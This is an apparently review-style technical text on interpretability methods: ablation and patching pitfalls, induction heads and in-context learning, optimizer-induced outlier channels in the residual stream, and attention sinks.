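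Replacing a unit's activation with its mean can do more damage than setting it to zero, as Morcos and colleagues found in their convolutional networks. This is likely because many of these units output 0 on most images. If a unit outputs 0 on nine images out of ten and 10 on the other, its mean is 1, a value it never outputs.

A third option is to replace the unit's value with its value on another, randomly chosen input. The combination of values may then be unusual, even though each value is ordinary by itself. Suppose two units are always equal and a later unit responds to the difference between them. Replacing the value of one creates a difference that the network never produced by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of interventions push activations outside their natural range, and mentions experiments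 that multiply a feature's strength by up to 15. Some of these shifts are harmless because nothing later in the network responds to them, but the rest can switch on circuits that are otherwise inactive.

Redundancy produces the opposite error. If an output takes the larger of two units that always agree, removing either one has no effect, even though removing both badly damages the output. Leavitt and Morcos raise this problem for all studies that remove single units, and note that when another group removed units cumulatively, selectivity looked mildly beneficial. Some training methods may encourage redundancy. Dropout, for instance, switches off random units during training, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could withstand this by storing the same information in several places.

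Later layers can also compensate for an ablated component. This backup is hard to find in the intact network because it does nothing until the ablation happens. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and after its removal a later head, previously idle, adds 2. The score falls by only 1, so an experimenter would underestimate the first head's contribution by two-thirds. Holding the later heads at their normal outputs during the ablation would reveal the full 3. According to Makelov, Lange and Nanda, McGrath and colleagues found this kind of backup behaviour in large language models in 2023.

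Even with a good replacement value, the damage means little without a matched control. Lu and colleagues' lesions of topographic networks and Nandan and colleagues' removal of universal neurons both lacked one.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Researchers often use patching, which replaces an activation with its value from a chosen input. For example, they might run a model on "The Colosseum is in" while giving one component the value it had for "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to carry the location. Patching a single direction within a component, rather than the whole component, would locate the information more precisely.

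Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show with a network of three hidden units how a patch along one direction can succeed for the wrong reason. For an input x, the hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x, and the signal passes through h₃. The unit h₁ also follows the input, but it doesn't affect the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

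We now run the network on an input of 1 and patch in the value from an input of 5, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The two inputs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂. The patch spreads this difference over both units, adding 2 to each. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ also gives 5, but in normal use no signal reaches the output through h₁ or h₂.

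Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. Given a sentence where Mary and John go to a shop and John hands something to somebody, the model correctly names Mary. To avoid repeating "John", it uses the order in which the two names first appear. They searched for a direction that encodes this order and measured what fraction of the score gap between the right and wrong names is removed by patching along it.

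| What they patched | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|
| One direction in the small network of layer 8 | 46.7% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the layer's output | 13.5% |
| All the activations in that small network | −8% |
| One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part that the later step cannot read | 127.5% |
| The whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% |

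The first direction seems important for encoding the order, but replacing everything in the same place does not have the same effect. If both results were genuine, another direction there would have to cancel the first almost exactly. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely, because they expect similar directions in every such layer between two components that exchange information.

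In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and see these directions as reflecting how networks distribute information. They test h₃, the one direction everyone accepts as genuine, by removing its ineffective part. The patch then moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would also fail the test.

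That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patches with directions of length 1, which makes the output 5, but the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5. Only one direction affects the output in this toy network, so the test cannot distinguish a genuine pathway from a dormant one.

The dispute therefore depends on the GPT-2 result. Wu and colleagues point out that the patch in layer 8 changed the model's chosen name only 4.2% of the time, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, so half the gap is a lot for one component. The comparison with the whole layer seems to be the strongest evidence for Makelov and colleagues, but it is not a clean test either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the direction they accept as genuine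 also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream. A search for the direction with the greatest effect will tend to find one whose measured effect is inflated.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

An ablation can avoid all these problems and still lead us to misdescribe what a part does. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors and engineers understand it completely. Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

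Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as those that add two numbers, and one game may happen to use an operation that the other two do not. Someone applying the usual reasoning from lesions would wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only by Donkey Kong is specialized for that game.

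The lesion showed that Donkey Kong depends on the transistor, but not what the transistor contributes. Because the test covered only three games, a fourth might have needed it too, and the 1,565 others may not be useless. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Similarly, if removing a neuron makes a language model lose the fact that Paris is in France, calling it the Paris neuron would be premature until someone has tested many other facts and tasks.

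### Induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head attends to "sat" and makes it more probable as the next token. Researchers have a specific account of this computation and several kinds of evidence that models use it.

This normally takes two heads in different layers. One writes into each token's vector which token came before it, so the vector for "sat" records that "cat" preceded it. When "cat" appears again, the other head, called the induction head, attends to the token that followed "cat" earlier and copies it. Researchers usually test for this with a random sequence of tokens repeated in the same order, because the model cannot have memorised it.

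Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured it as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period. Models with one layer formed no induction heads and showed no such rise.

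Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the timing could have a common cause. Perhaps models learn at that point to combine heads across layers, which would make other mechanisms possible too. So they also changed the architecture. An attention head finds tokens by comparing its query with a vector for each token, called a key. They let each head blend the key of a token with that of the token before it:

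new key = s × (this token's key) + (1 − s) × (previous token's key)

where training sets s between 0 and 1. An induction head then no longer needs a helper in an earlier layer. Models with one layer now showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it sooner. The change could also have helped any other mechanism that uses the previous token, but the result is still much better evidence than the timing.

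Finally, they removed heads from trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of the measured in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not remove heads from their largest models.

### Which behaviour depends on induction heads?

In-context learning can also mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. In 12 language models, removing either kind lowered accuracy on such tasks. Heads that score highly as one kind tend to score fairly highly as the other, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation but spared heads in the top 2% for the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy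 about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered it a great deal.

Induction heads mattered more on Olsson and colleagues' measure in all but the smallest models, reversing the earlier order. The earlier finding was therefore about a different behaviour. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes that behaviour more closely. Models without their ordinary induction heads paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied word for word, because other heads copy whole words by meaning.

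Recent ablations of small models gave more mixed results. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head and compared the loss of copying ability with the loss from removing each of 24 random heads. Removing the induction head did significantly more harm in three models but not in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer often did as much harm as removing the induction head. Since the experiment removed only one induction head, others may have compensated for its loss.

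In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction heads by mixing repeated strings of random tokens into the early training data. In their smaller models, the heads appeared in earlier layers, but performance did not consistently improve. They then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and measured the change in accuracy on tasks specified by examples.

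| Model | Training text | Without induction heads | Without random heads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Ordinary | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.4 points |
| 0.5 billion parameters | With repeated strings | −10.3% | +3.8% | −14.1 points |
| 1 billion parameters | Ordinary | −19.5% | −4.0% | −15.5 points |
| 1 billion parameters | With repeated strings | −14.5% | −2.6% | −11.9 points |

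Sabry and Belz conclude that the models trained on ordinary text depend more on their induction heads. The third column supports this, but the order reverses in the smaller model after subtracting the effect of removing random heads. Their firmer result is that removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads in all 12 comparisons. This result does not necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt, because Sabry and Belz did not exclude function vector heads from removal.

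### Training without a reward for copying

These ablations all use finished models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models through training and found that induction appeared early and persisted, while the heads responsible for it changed. Some dominant heads lost the pattern altogether. Removing the final heads therefore reveals little about what earlier ones contributed. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, and they speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex mechanism. If so, induction heads would help the model develop its later ability to learn from examples, and ablating the finished model could not show this.

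Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a prevention experiment. They trained a billion-parameter model and left out of the loss every token that an induction head could predict, 31.7% of the total. These tokens stayed in the model's input, but it was not trained to predict them. They also trained a control for the first 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 93.7% in an ordinary model, 93.5% in the control and 13.3% in the model trained without loss on the predictable tokens.

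They then tested the fully trained models on 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals. The model without the reward scored 19.5% on average and the ordinary model 20.6%. When none of the examples in the prompt contained the right answer, the model without the reward scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. This second test puts a model that tends to copy at a disadvantage, so it does not show that induction heads make a model worse at learning tasks. But the ability to learn tasks from examples developed without the usual burst of induction heads, and at about the same time as in the ordinary model.

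The experiment did not remove induction heads entirely. One head still scored above 80% on the standard test of whether a head attends to the right earlier token, compared with 12 of the 128 heads in the ordinary model, and that may be enough to serve as scaffolding. The main comparison used only one seed, though two further runs and a larger model showed similar trends. *Patterning* (2026) reports preventing induction heads almost completely by giving certain tokens less weight in training. It used four seeds, but its model had only 3 million parameters.

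Şahin and colleagues' experiment also cannot show that copying requires induction heads, because it removed the reward for copying. Without that reward, a model would have copied badly whatever mechanism it used. The ablations and the changed architecture are better evidence for that claim because they left the reward in place.

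## Changing the optimizer: why a few coordinates grow large

Şahin and colleagues had to change the loss to stop most induction heads from forming, but that change also removed the reward for copying. Outlier channels, the few coordinates of the residual stream with far larger values than the rest, allow a cleaner test. A symmetry of the transformer implies that the function the network computes cannot explain why large values line up with single coordinates. Researchers can therefore keep the task and the network fixed and change only how the optimizer treats coordinates.

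### Turning the axes

Hidden units that keep their connections can swap places without changing the network's output, like the neurons in Wilson and Bednar's thought experiment. The residual stream has a larger symmetry, because layers read from it and write to it only through matrices. Suppose the stream holds the vector (3, 4) and a unit reads it with the weights (2, 1), which gives 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. If we rotate the axes so that the same vector has the coordinates (5, 0), the unit's weights become (2, −1), and the result is still 5 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 10. If we adjust every matrix in this way, the model computes the same output, although the numbers in its residual stream have changed.

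Hidden units lack this freedom because each one applies a fixed function to its own sum. One common function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (3, −4) into (3, 0). If we rotate the axes so that the same vector becomes (5, 0), the function leaves it unchanged. The architecture therefore makes the individual units of a hidden layer special, but not the coordinates of the residual stream.

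Normalization can break the symmetry. Most transformers rescale the stream before a layer reads it. A common method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, and both operations depend on the choice of axes. A simpler normalization divides the vector by its overall size and multiplies it by one learned number. This doesn't depend on the axes, so a transformer that uses it has the full symmetry.

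One direction of the residual stream could still become much stronger than the others by chance, but it would almost never lie along an axis. A strong feature in a random direction contributes about 1/√d of its size to each of d coordinates, which is less than 3% when d is 1,280. If large values keep appearing in single coordinates, something other than the network's function must be aligning strong directions with the axes.

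### Measuring heavy tails

Kurtosis measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / (average of (x − mean)²)²

Here the averages are over the coordinates of one token's vector. A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with 999 zeros and one value of 100 has a kurtosis of about 998. Many papers subtract 3 and report the excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian.

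Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why kurtosis should be about 3 in a model whose axes are not special. If every feature points in a random direction, its contributions to the coordinates look like draws from a Gaussian, and a sum of Gaussian draws is also Gaussian. A kurtosis well above 3 therefore shows that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule this out, because features could line up with the axes and still have strengths that follow a Gaussian.

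### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Tim Dettmers had reported that some coordinates in large transformers reach up to 20 times the size of any other. Elhage and colleagues followed up on this in their own 200-million-parameter model, counting any value above 6 or below -6 as an outlier. A typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates. The kurtosis of its activations was far above 3, but it fell almost exactly to 3 when they applied a random rotation.

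They first suspected normalization, so they trained a model whose normalization used a single learned scale and did not subtract the mean. It performed as well as the original, and its tails were at least as heavy.

Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses digits, so it might help to keep large features in coordinates of their own. Elhage and colleagues tested this by rotating the trained model, adjusting every matrix as in the example above. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and the rotation changed it by far less than it varies between seeds. The finished model's performance therefore did not depend on its large features lying along the axes.

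Precision might still matter during training, so they also trained two models with built-in rotations. The first applied the same fixed random rotation whenever a layer read from the residual stream and the reverse rotation whenever a layer wrote to it, so all the layers shared one set of axes and the stream used another. The second used a different random rotation for every read and every write, so no two layers shared a set of axes.

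Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary one, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the residual stream. But when measured in the axes in which the layers worked, the heavy tails reappeared in the model with the shared rotation, while only slight tails remained in the model with independent rotations. The outliers seem to arise only when many layers work in the same axes and reinforce one another.

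Training the model with independent rotations was an unusually clean prevention experiment. The rotations do not limit what the network can compute, since the matrices next to them can compensate, and the loss did not get worse. However, the rotations prevented only alignment with the axes. The stream could still have contained a very strong direction spread over many coordinates, which kurtosis would not reveal.

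This left the optimizer as the most likely remaining explanation. Elhage and colleagues attributed the effect to Adam only tentatively, because they had reached that conclusion by elimination and a mechanism they hadn't identified could also have been involved.

### Why Adam sees coordinates

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v). It then moves the weight by

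step = −η × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On the first step, after a standard correction for the averages having started at zero, m is the gradient itself and √v is its absolute value. Every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by almost exactly η, however steep or shallow its slope.

Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 4). Ignoring the minus sign, plain gradient descent moves along (3, 4), while Adam moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), gradient descent moves along (5, 0), which is the same direction as before. Adam now moves along (1, 0), which is also the direction of the gradient. The loss is the same in both sets of axes, but Adam's two steps are about 8 degrees apart. With a gradient of (100, 1), they would be about 44 degrees apart.

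Adam works the same way if the two axes are swapped. It treats the axes differently from other directions but treats all the axes alike, so the random seed can determine which coordinates become large. This is consistent with massive activations moving to other coordinates when the seed changes.

The worked example does not explain why a few coordinates grow so much. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of outliers in the hidden units of three image models trained with AdamW on increasing amounts of data. They split each weight matrix into components ordered by how much each can stretch its input. In the ninth layer, the three strongest components accounted for 19% of the largest activation in the least trained model and 99% in the most trained. This shows which part of the weights produces the outliers, but not why Adam enlarges it. The three models also differ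 in more than the length of their training.

### Training without Adam's axes

The simplest direct test is to replace Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the plain gradient calculated on small batches of data. In a 12-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD. The SGD model reached the same loss, although it needed about 16 times as many steps, so it did not lack outliers simply because it had learned less.

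Replacing Adam with SGD removes both Adam's dependence on the axes and its separate step sizes. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) separates the two with an optimizer called OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to the gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes, and rotates that step back. OrthoAdam keeps separate step sizes, but they apply along axes unrelated to the model's own.

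They compared optimizers on a 130-million-parameter GPT-2. The models in the first five rows below all used a single-scale normalization and a modified softmax that let a head attend to nothing. Softmax is the formula that divides up attention. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Optimizer and design | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
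| RMSProp (Adam without the average of gradients) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam, but with a separate scale for each coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam, but with the ordinary softmax | 323.0 | 27.3 |

OrthoAdam removed the outliers with almost no effect on perplexity. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, combining it with the modified softmax lowered the kurtosis from 352 to 3.0 for tokens after the first, without increasing perplexity.

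The last two rows show that Adam is not the only possible cause. Giving each coordinate its own scale brought the outliers back even with OrthoAdam, although Elhage and colleagues had found that removing those scales did not eliminate outliers under Adam. The results are compatible if either cause is enough by itself, because the outliers then remain when only one is removed, just as ablating one of two redundant units may not change the output.

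The effect of the ordinary softmax is harder to explain. In another comparison, OrthoAdam with the ordinary softmax lowered the kurtosis of later tokens from 142 to 20, but that of the first token only from 515 to 446. Most of the remaining outliers are therefore massive activations at the first token. These have a role in attention, but that role doesn't explain why they line up with single coordinates. Something else in these runs must have favoured the axes, possibly the rotation itself. Rotating a million weights together would take a matrix with a trillion entries, so a practical version presumably rotates them in smaller pieces and may leave some trace of the original axes.

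### A billion-parameter model without the usual outliers

Engineers have a practical reason to prevent outliers. To save memory, they often store a model's numbers in a few bits, and four bits allow only 16 values. If most activations lie between −1 and 1 but one reaches 100, 16 evenly spaced values covering that range are about 7 apart, so the ordinary activations all round to the same value.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and no outliers appeared. They replaced Adam with Muon for most weights. As *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains, Adam rescales each weight separately, whereas Muon rescales the gradient of a whole weight matrix along directions that the gradient itself determines. If we rotate the coordinate axes,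 those directions rotate with them.

Muon alone was not enough, because its users usually still train the embeddings (the vectors that initially represent the tokens) with Adam, and these go straight into the residual stream. Park and colleagues therefore added a learned matrix that mixes the coordinates of the embeddings and used a normalization with a single scale. They compared the changes in shorter runs of 100 billion tokens.

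| Training | Excess kurtosis | Average score on 10 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 41.5 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 | 41.0 |
| Muon and one of the two other changes | 66.69 or 703.23 | 41.8 or 40.0 |
| All three changes | 0.04 | 41.4 |

The outliers disappeared only when Park and colleagues removed all three sources of dependence on the axes, and benchmark scores barely changed. When they stored the fully trained model in four bits, it averaged 35.7, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Attention sinks remained, so a model can have sinks without outlier channels.

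*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024) provides similar evidence with SOAP, another optimizer that avoids treating each weight separately. Using SOAP with a transformer block that lacks the usual normalization greatly reduced outliers. Storing the resulting 125-million-parameter model in eight bits raised its perplexity only from 14.71 to 14.87, while perplexity rose from 16.00 to 63.4 with the standard block and Adam. The paper reports that both changes also reduce outliers in models with up to 7 billion parameters, without slowing training.

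These results also show that we can learn little from finding outlier channels in many different language models. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the pre-training optimizers of 28 leading language models, and every one that developers have disclosed is a variant of Adam or Muon. Even the developers who chose Muon trained some weights with a form of Adam. Comparing models across seeds or companies would therefore not reveal an effect of the optimizer they share.

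### Which optimizers depend on the axes?

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives a general test of whether an optimizer depends on the axes. Two copies of a network start with weights that differ by a rotation but compute the same function, and both train on the same data in the same order. If the optimizer does not depend on the axes, the copies should continue to compute the same function.

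Singh tried this on attention heads in small transformers learning to add numbers modulo 47. A head's scores depend only on the product of its query and key weight matrices, so applying the same rotation to both leaves every score unchanged.

Rounding errors can make any two runs drift apart, so Singh also trained pairs that differed only by a perturbation of about one part in 10 million. After one step with Adam, the rotated pair's outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as the perturbed pair's. By the end of training, the products of the rotated pair's query and key matrices were 56% apart. With SGD, the rotated pair stayed as close together as the perturbed pair. With Muon, both pairs drifted apart by similar amounts, which suggests numerical instability rather than a dependence on the axes.

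Other optimizers can be classified mathematically in the same way. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam in which all the weights share one step size do not depend on the axes. The optimizers that depend on them are Adam, RMSProp, Lion, Adafactor and one that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient. This dependence makes coordinate-aligned outliers possible, but Singh did not test whether all these optimizers produce them.

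Singh's experiments also show why SGD is an imperfect control for Adam. One task was to recover a simple hidden matrix from too few measurements to determine it uniquely. The error was 0.570 with Adam and 0.201 with the shared step size. A third version, which kept different step sizes for different rows of a matrix but did not depend on the axes in question, had an error of 0.461. By this measure, about 30% of the difference between Adam and the shared-step version came from Adam's dependence on those axes, and the rest came from unequal step sizes. OrthoAdam keeps step sizes unequal, so it is better evidence than SGD about what causes outlier channels.

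### Adam's axes may help it train

Adam's dependence on the coordinate system may be useful even though it produces useless side effects. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) trained networks by rotating the gradients, passing them to Adam, and rotating Adam's steps back. Randomly rotating all the weights together slowed the training of GPT-2 by 16% and that of an image transformer by 96%. It hardly affected a convolutional network, a type for which Adam has less advantage over SGD.

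This is consistent with the good results of OrthoAdam and the equal losses of Elhage and colleagues' rotated models, because those rotations did not mix the weights of different layers. Maes and colleagues found that rotating each layer separately did less harm than rotating all the weights together, and that rotating only among the weights that feed the same unit did no harm. When a rotation mixes all the weights, Adam can no longer give one layer larger steps than another. This may cause much of the slowdown, and it has little to do with the coordinates of the residual stream.

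The ordinary axes are also not the best ones for Adam. When Maes and colleagues rotated the axes to line up with the main directions of each layer's gradient, GPT-2 trained faster than it did without rotation.

Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, offers an explanation based on how the slopes for different weights affect one another. During training, these effects concentrate within separate blocks of weights, and the blocks differ strongly from each other. Zhang proves that this structure makes Adam's rescaling effective. However, Maes and colleagues found that the many small effects between blocks together changed the gradient more than the large effects within blocks did, so the block structure may be only part of the reason.

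Researchers therefore have good reason to use Adam even if aligning large values with coordinates is useless. In Kaznatcheev and Kording's terms, the field selected Adam because it trains transformers quickly, and outlier channels were a byproduct.

### What the large values carry

The rotation and optimizer experiments show that the alignment of large values with single coordinates is an artifact, but the values may still carry information.

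The alignment seems to be a by-product that the model does not use. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates trained language models in a way that removes the outliers from the residual stream without changing the output. With this method, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model stored in four bits kept 99% of its zero-shot performance.

A rotation, however, preserves the information in the large value. If one of 4,096 coordinates has the value 1,000, a rotation can replace it with values of about 16 in every coordinate, and the adjusted matrices can still recover the original value. Setting the coordinate to zero would remove that information. A model can therefore fail after the ablation even if the rotation doesn't affect its output.

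The same outlier channels are large whatever the input, so Kaul and colleagues suspect that they correspond to nothing meaningful in the text. This inference does not follow, because a network can depend on a constant, as in the example of the unit that always equals 1.

The measurements are mixed on whether the strong direction disappears or only spreads out. With OrthoAdam and the modified softmax, the largest value at tokens after the first fell from 3,801 to 333 in the 350-million-parameter model, a factor of 11. A model of this size usually has 1,024 coordinates, and spreading one large value randomly over that many would by itself lower the maximum by a factor of about 9. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest value fell by a factor of 53. Spreading it over the 2,048 coordinates usual at that size would explain a factor of only about 13, so the vector probably became smaller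 too.

*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links the outliers to how often tokens occur in the training data. It finds outliers in language and image transformers but not in protein or audio transformers, and attributes their absence to the much smaller vocabularies of those models. It also reports that the harm from removing outliers varied during training and disappeared after about a million steps. A network's dependence on its outliers may therefore change while the outliers remain.

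*TWEO*, however, calls extreme outliers an artifact that does not depend on the data. It describes a loss term that reduces them from over 10,000 to below 20. The two accounts may concern different outliers, because values above 10,000 are more typical of massive activations. Both could also be partly right about the same outliers. Uneven word frequencies might create a strong direction in the stream, and Adam might then align it with a coordinate.

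One could test this by training matching models with Adam and OrthoAdam and finding the direction of largest activation in each. If those directions carry the same information about word frequency, and removing them does similar damage, then Adam determined only where the information was stored. If the OrthoAdam model has no such direction, the optimizer probably caused the large value as well as its location.

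Changing the optimizer late in training does not show whether the original optimizer caused the outliers. Chavan and colleagues used Muon to fine-tune an image model after long training with AdamW, and this did little to reduce the model's outliers. An optimizer that does not favour the coordinate axes does not inherently push existing large values away from them.

### Do ordinary coordinates mean anything?

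Most coordinates never become outliers, but they may still differ slightly from arbitrary directions. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared coordinates across 12 language models. It matched each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of another, then measured their correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 in the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small difference that was positive for every pair of models. The models' own axes also matched brain scans and linguistic features slightly better than rotated ones did, though far less well than the best axes the researchers could find.

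This advantage was almost absent in an untrained network and grew during training. De Varda and colleagues suggest Adam may be responsible. Hidden units are special by design and can become similar in different models. Adam may cause some coordinates of the residual stream to take on the response preferences of a few hidden units. Repeating the comparison on models trained with OrthoAdam would test this explanation.

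They also found that linguistic features are easier to read from a few coordinates in a model's own axes, and propose that this might reduce interference between features. But a rotation preserves the angles between features, so it doesn't change any interference that depends on those angles. If the alignment has a benefit, it is more likely to arise during training, when Adam treats coordinates separately. Because of the alignment, a single coordinate can tell researchers a little more than a random direction, even if the model doesn't depend on this difference.

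### Directions that follow the content

Because of the symmetry, individual coordinates cannot have a special role in the function, but relations between directions can. The unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into scores for possible next tokens, has a direction for each token. Rotating the model rotates the residual stream and these directions together, so the angles between them stay the same and can affect the output.

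Guda argued in 2026 that the direction of the token a model is about to predict is privileged in this sense. Unlike an outlier channel, this direction changes with the content. It lay about 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which the residual stream varied most across prompts. Angles this large are not very surprising, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually within a degree or so of a right angle.

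Guda also set aside the predicted token's direction and scrambled the remaining directions with the most variation while models wrote text. The output changed after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 22.9 for a random set of directions. But scrambling high-variation directions moves the stream further than scrambling random ones, so this control can't separate the effect of the directions' relation to the prediction from the effect of a larger disturbance.

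In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) used a better-matched control in 12-layer models with 125 million parameters. Attention heads average information across tokens in directions nearly at right angles to the one that determines the model's prediction. Rotating this information 10 degrees towards the prediction direction before the averaging raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. Without averaging across tokens, the two rotations did almost equal damage. Oskin concludes that keeping the information away from the prediction direction stops the averaging from blurring predictions together.

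In these models, the angle to the prediction direction was functional, but the choice of axes was arbitrary. Oskin inserted 13 different fixed rotations in 25 training runs, and the resulting models were equally good. Models could also adopt a random set of axes that Oskin had prescribed before training, and they performed no worse on later tests.

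## Changing the architecture: attention sinks and massive activations

Kaul and colleagues' optimizer removed most of the outliers, but a few extreme values remained at the first token when the model used the ordinary softmax. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named such values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. The tokens that carry them usually also attract most of the attention, and such tokens are called attention sinks. To find out what purpose massive activations and attention sinks serve, researchers have changed softmax and the normalization that precedes each layer.

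### Weights that have to add up to one

An attention head gives a score s to every token it can see and turns the scores into weights with the softmax formula:

weight of token j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

The head also computes a value vector for each token. It multiplies each value vector by its token's weight and adds the sum to the residual stream. Because the weights always add up to one, the head can't turn off by giving every token zero weight. If it normally attends to apostrophes and there are none, it still spreads its full weight over the other tokens.

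Kaul and colleagues add 1 to the softmax denominator. This has the same effect as adding a token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero, so the head can give every real token a weight close to zero. The table shows how much attention four tokens receive under each formula.

| Scores | Softmax | With the added 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −4, −4, −4, −4 | 25% each | 1.7% each, 93.2% to nothing |
| 4, −4, −4, −4 | 99.9% to the first token | 98.1% to the first token, 1.8% to nothing |

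In the top row, softmax makes the head output an average of four irrelevant tokens' value vectors. An ordinary head can avoid this by always giving one uninformative token a high score and keeping that token's value vector close to zero. The head then puts 99.9% of its weight on a token that contributes almost nothing.

The first token is a convenient attention sink because tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so it is the only one they can all attend to. When Kaul and colleagues let all tokens attend to the first ten, one of those ten became the sink, with each equally likely. In a 130-million-parameter GPT-2, adding 1 to the softmax denominator cut the first token's share of all attention from 46% to 4% without harming performance.

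Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, surveyed more than 200 studies and found that sinks also occur outside chatbots, at separator tokens in older language models and at background patches in image transformers. These tokens and patches carry little information.

### A way for a head to do nothing

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that works this way. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the beginning of the text. The marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head's output is large after an apostrophe and very small otherwise. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports unusually short value vectors at the first token in Llama 3 8B.

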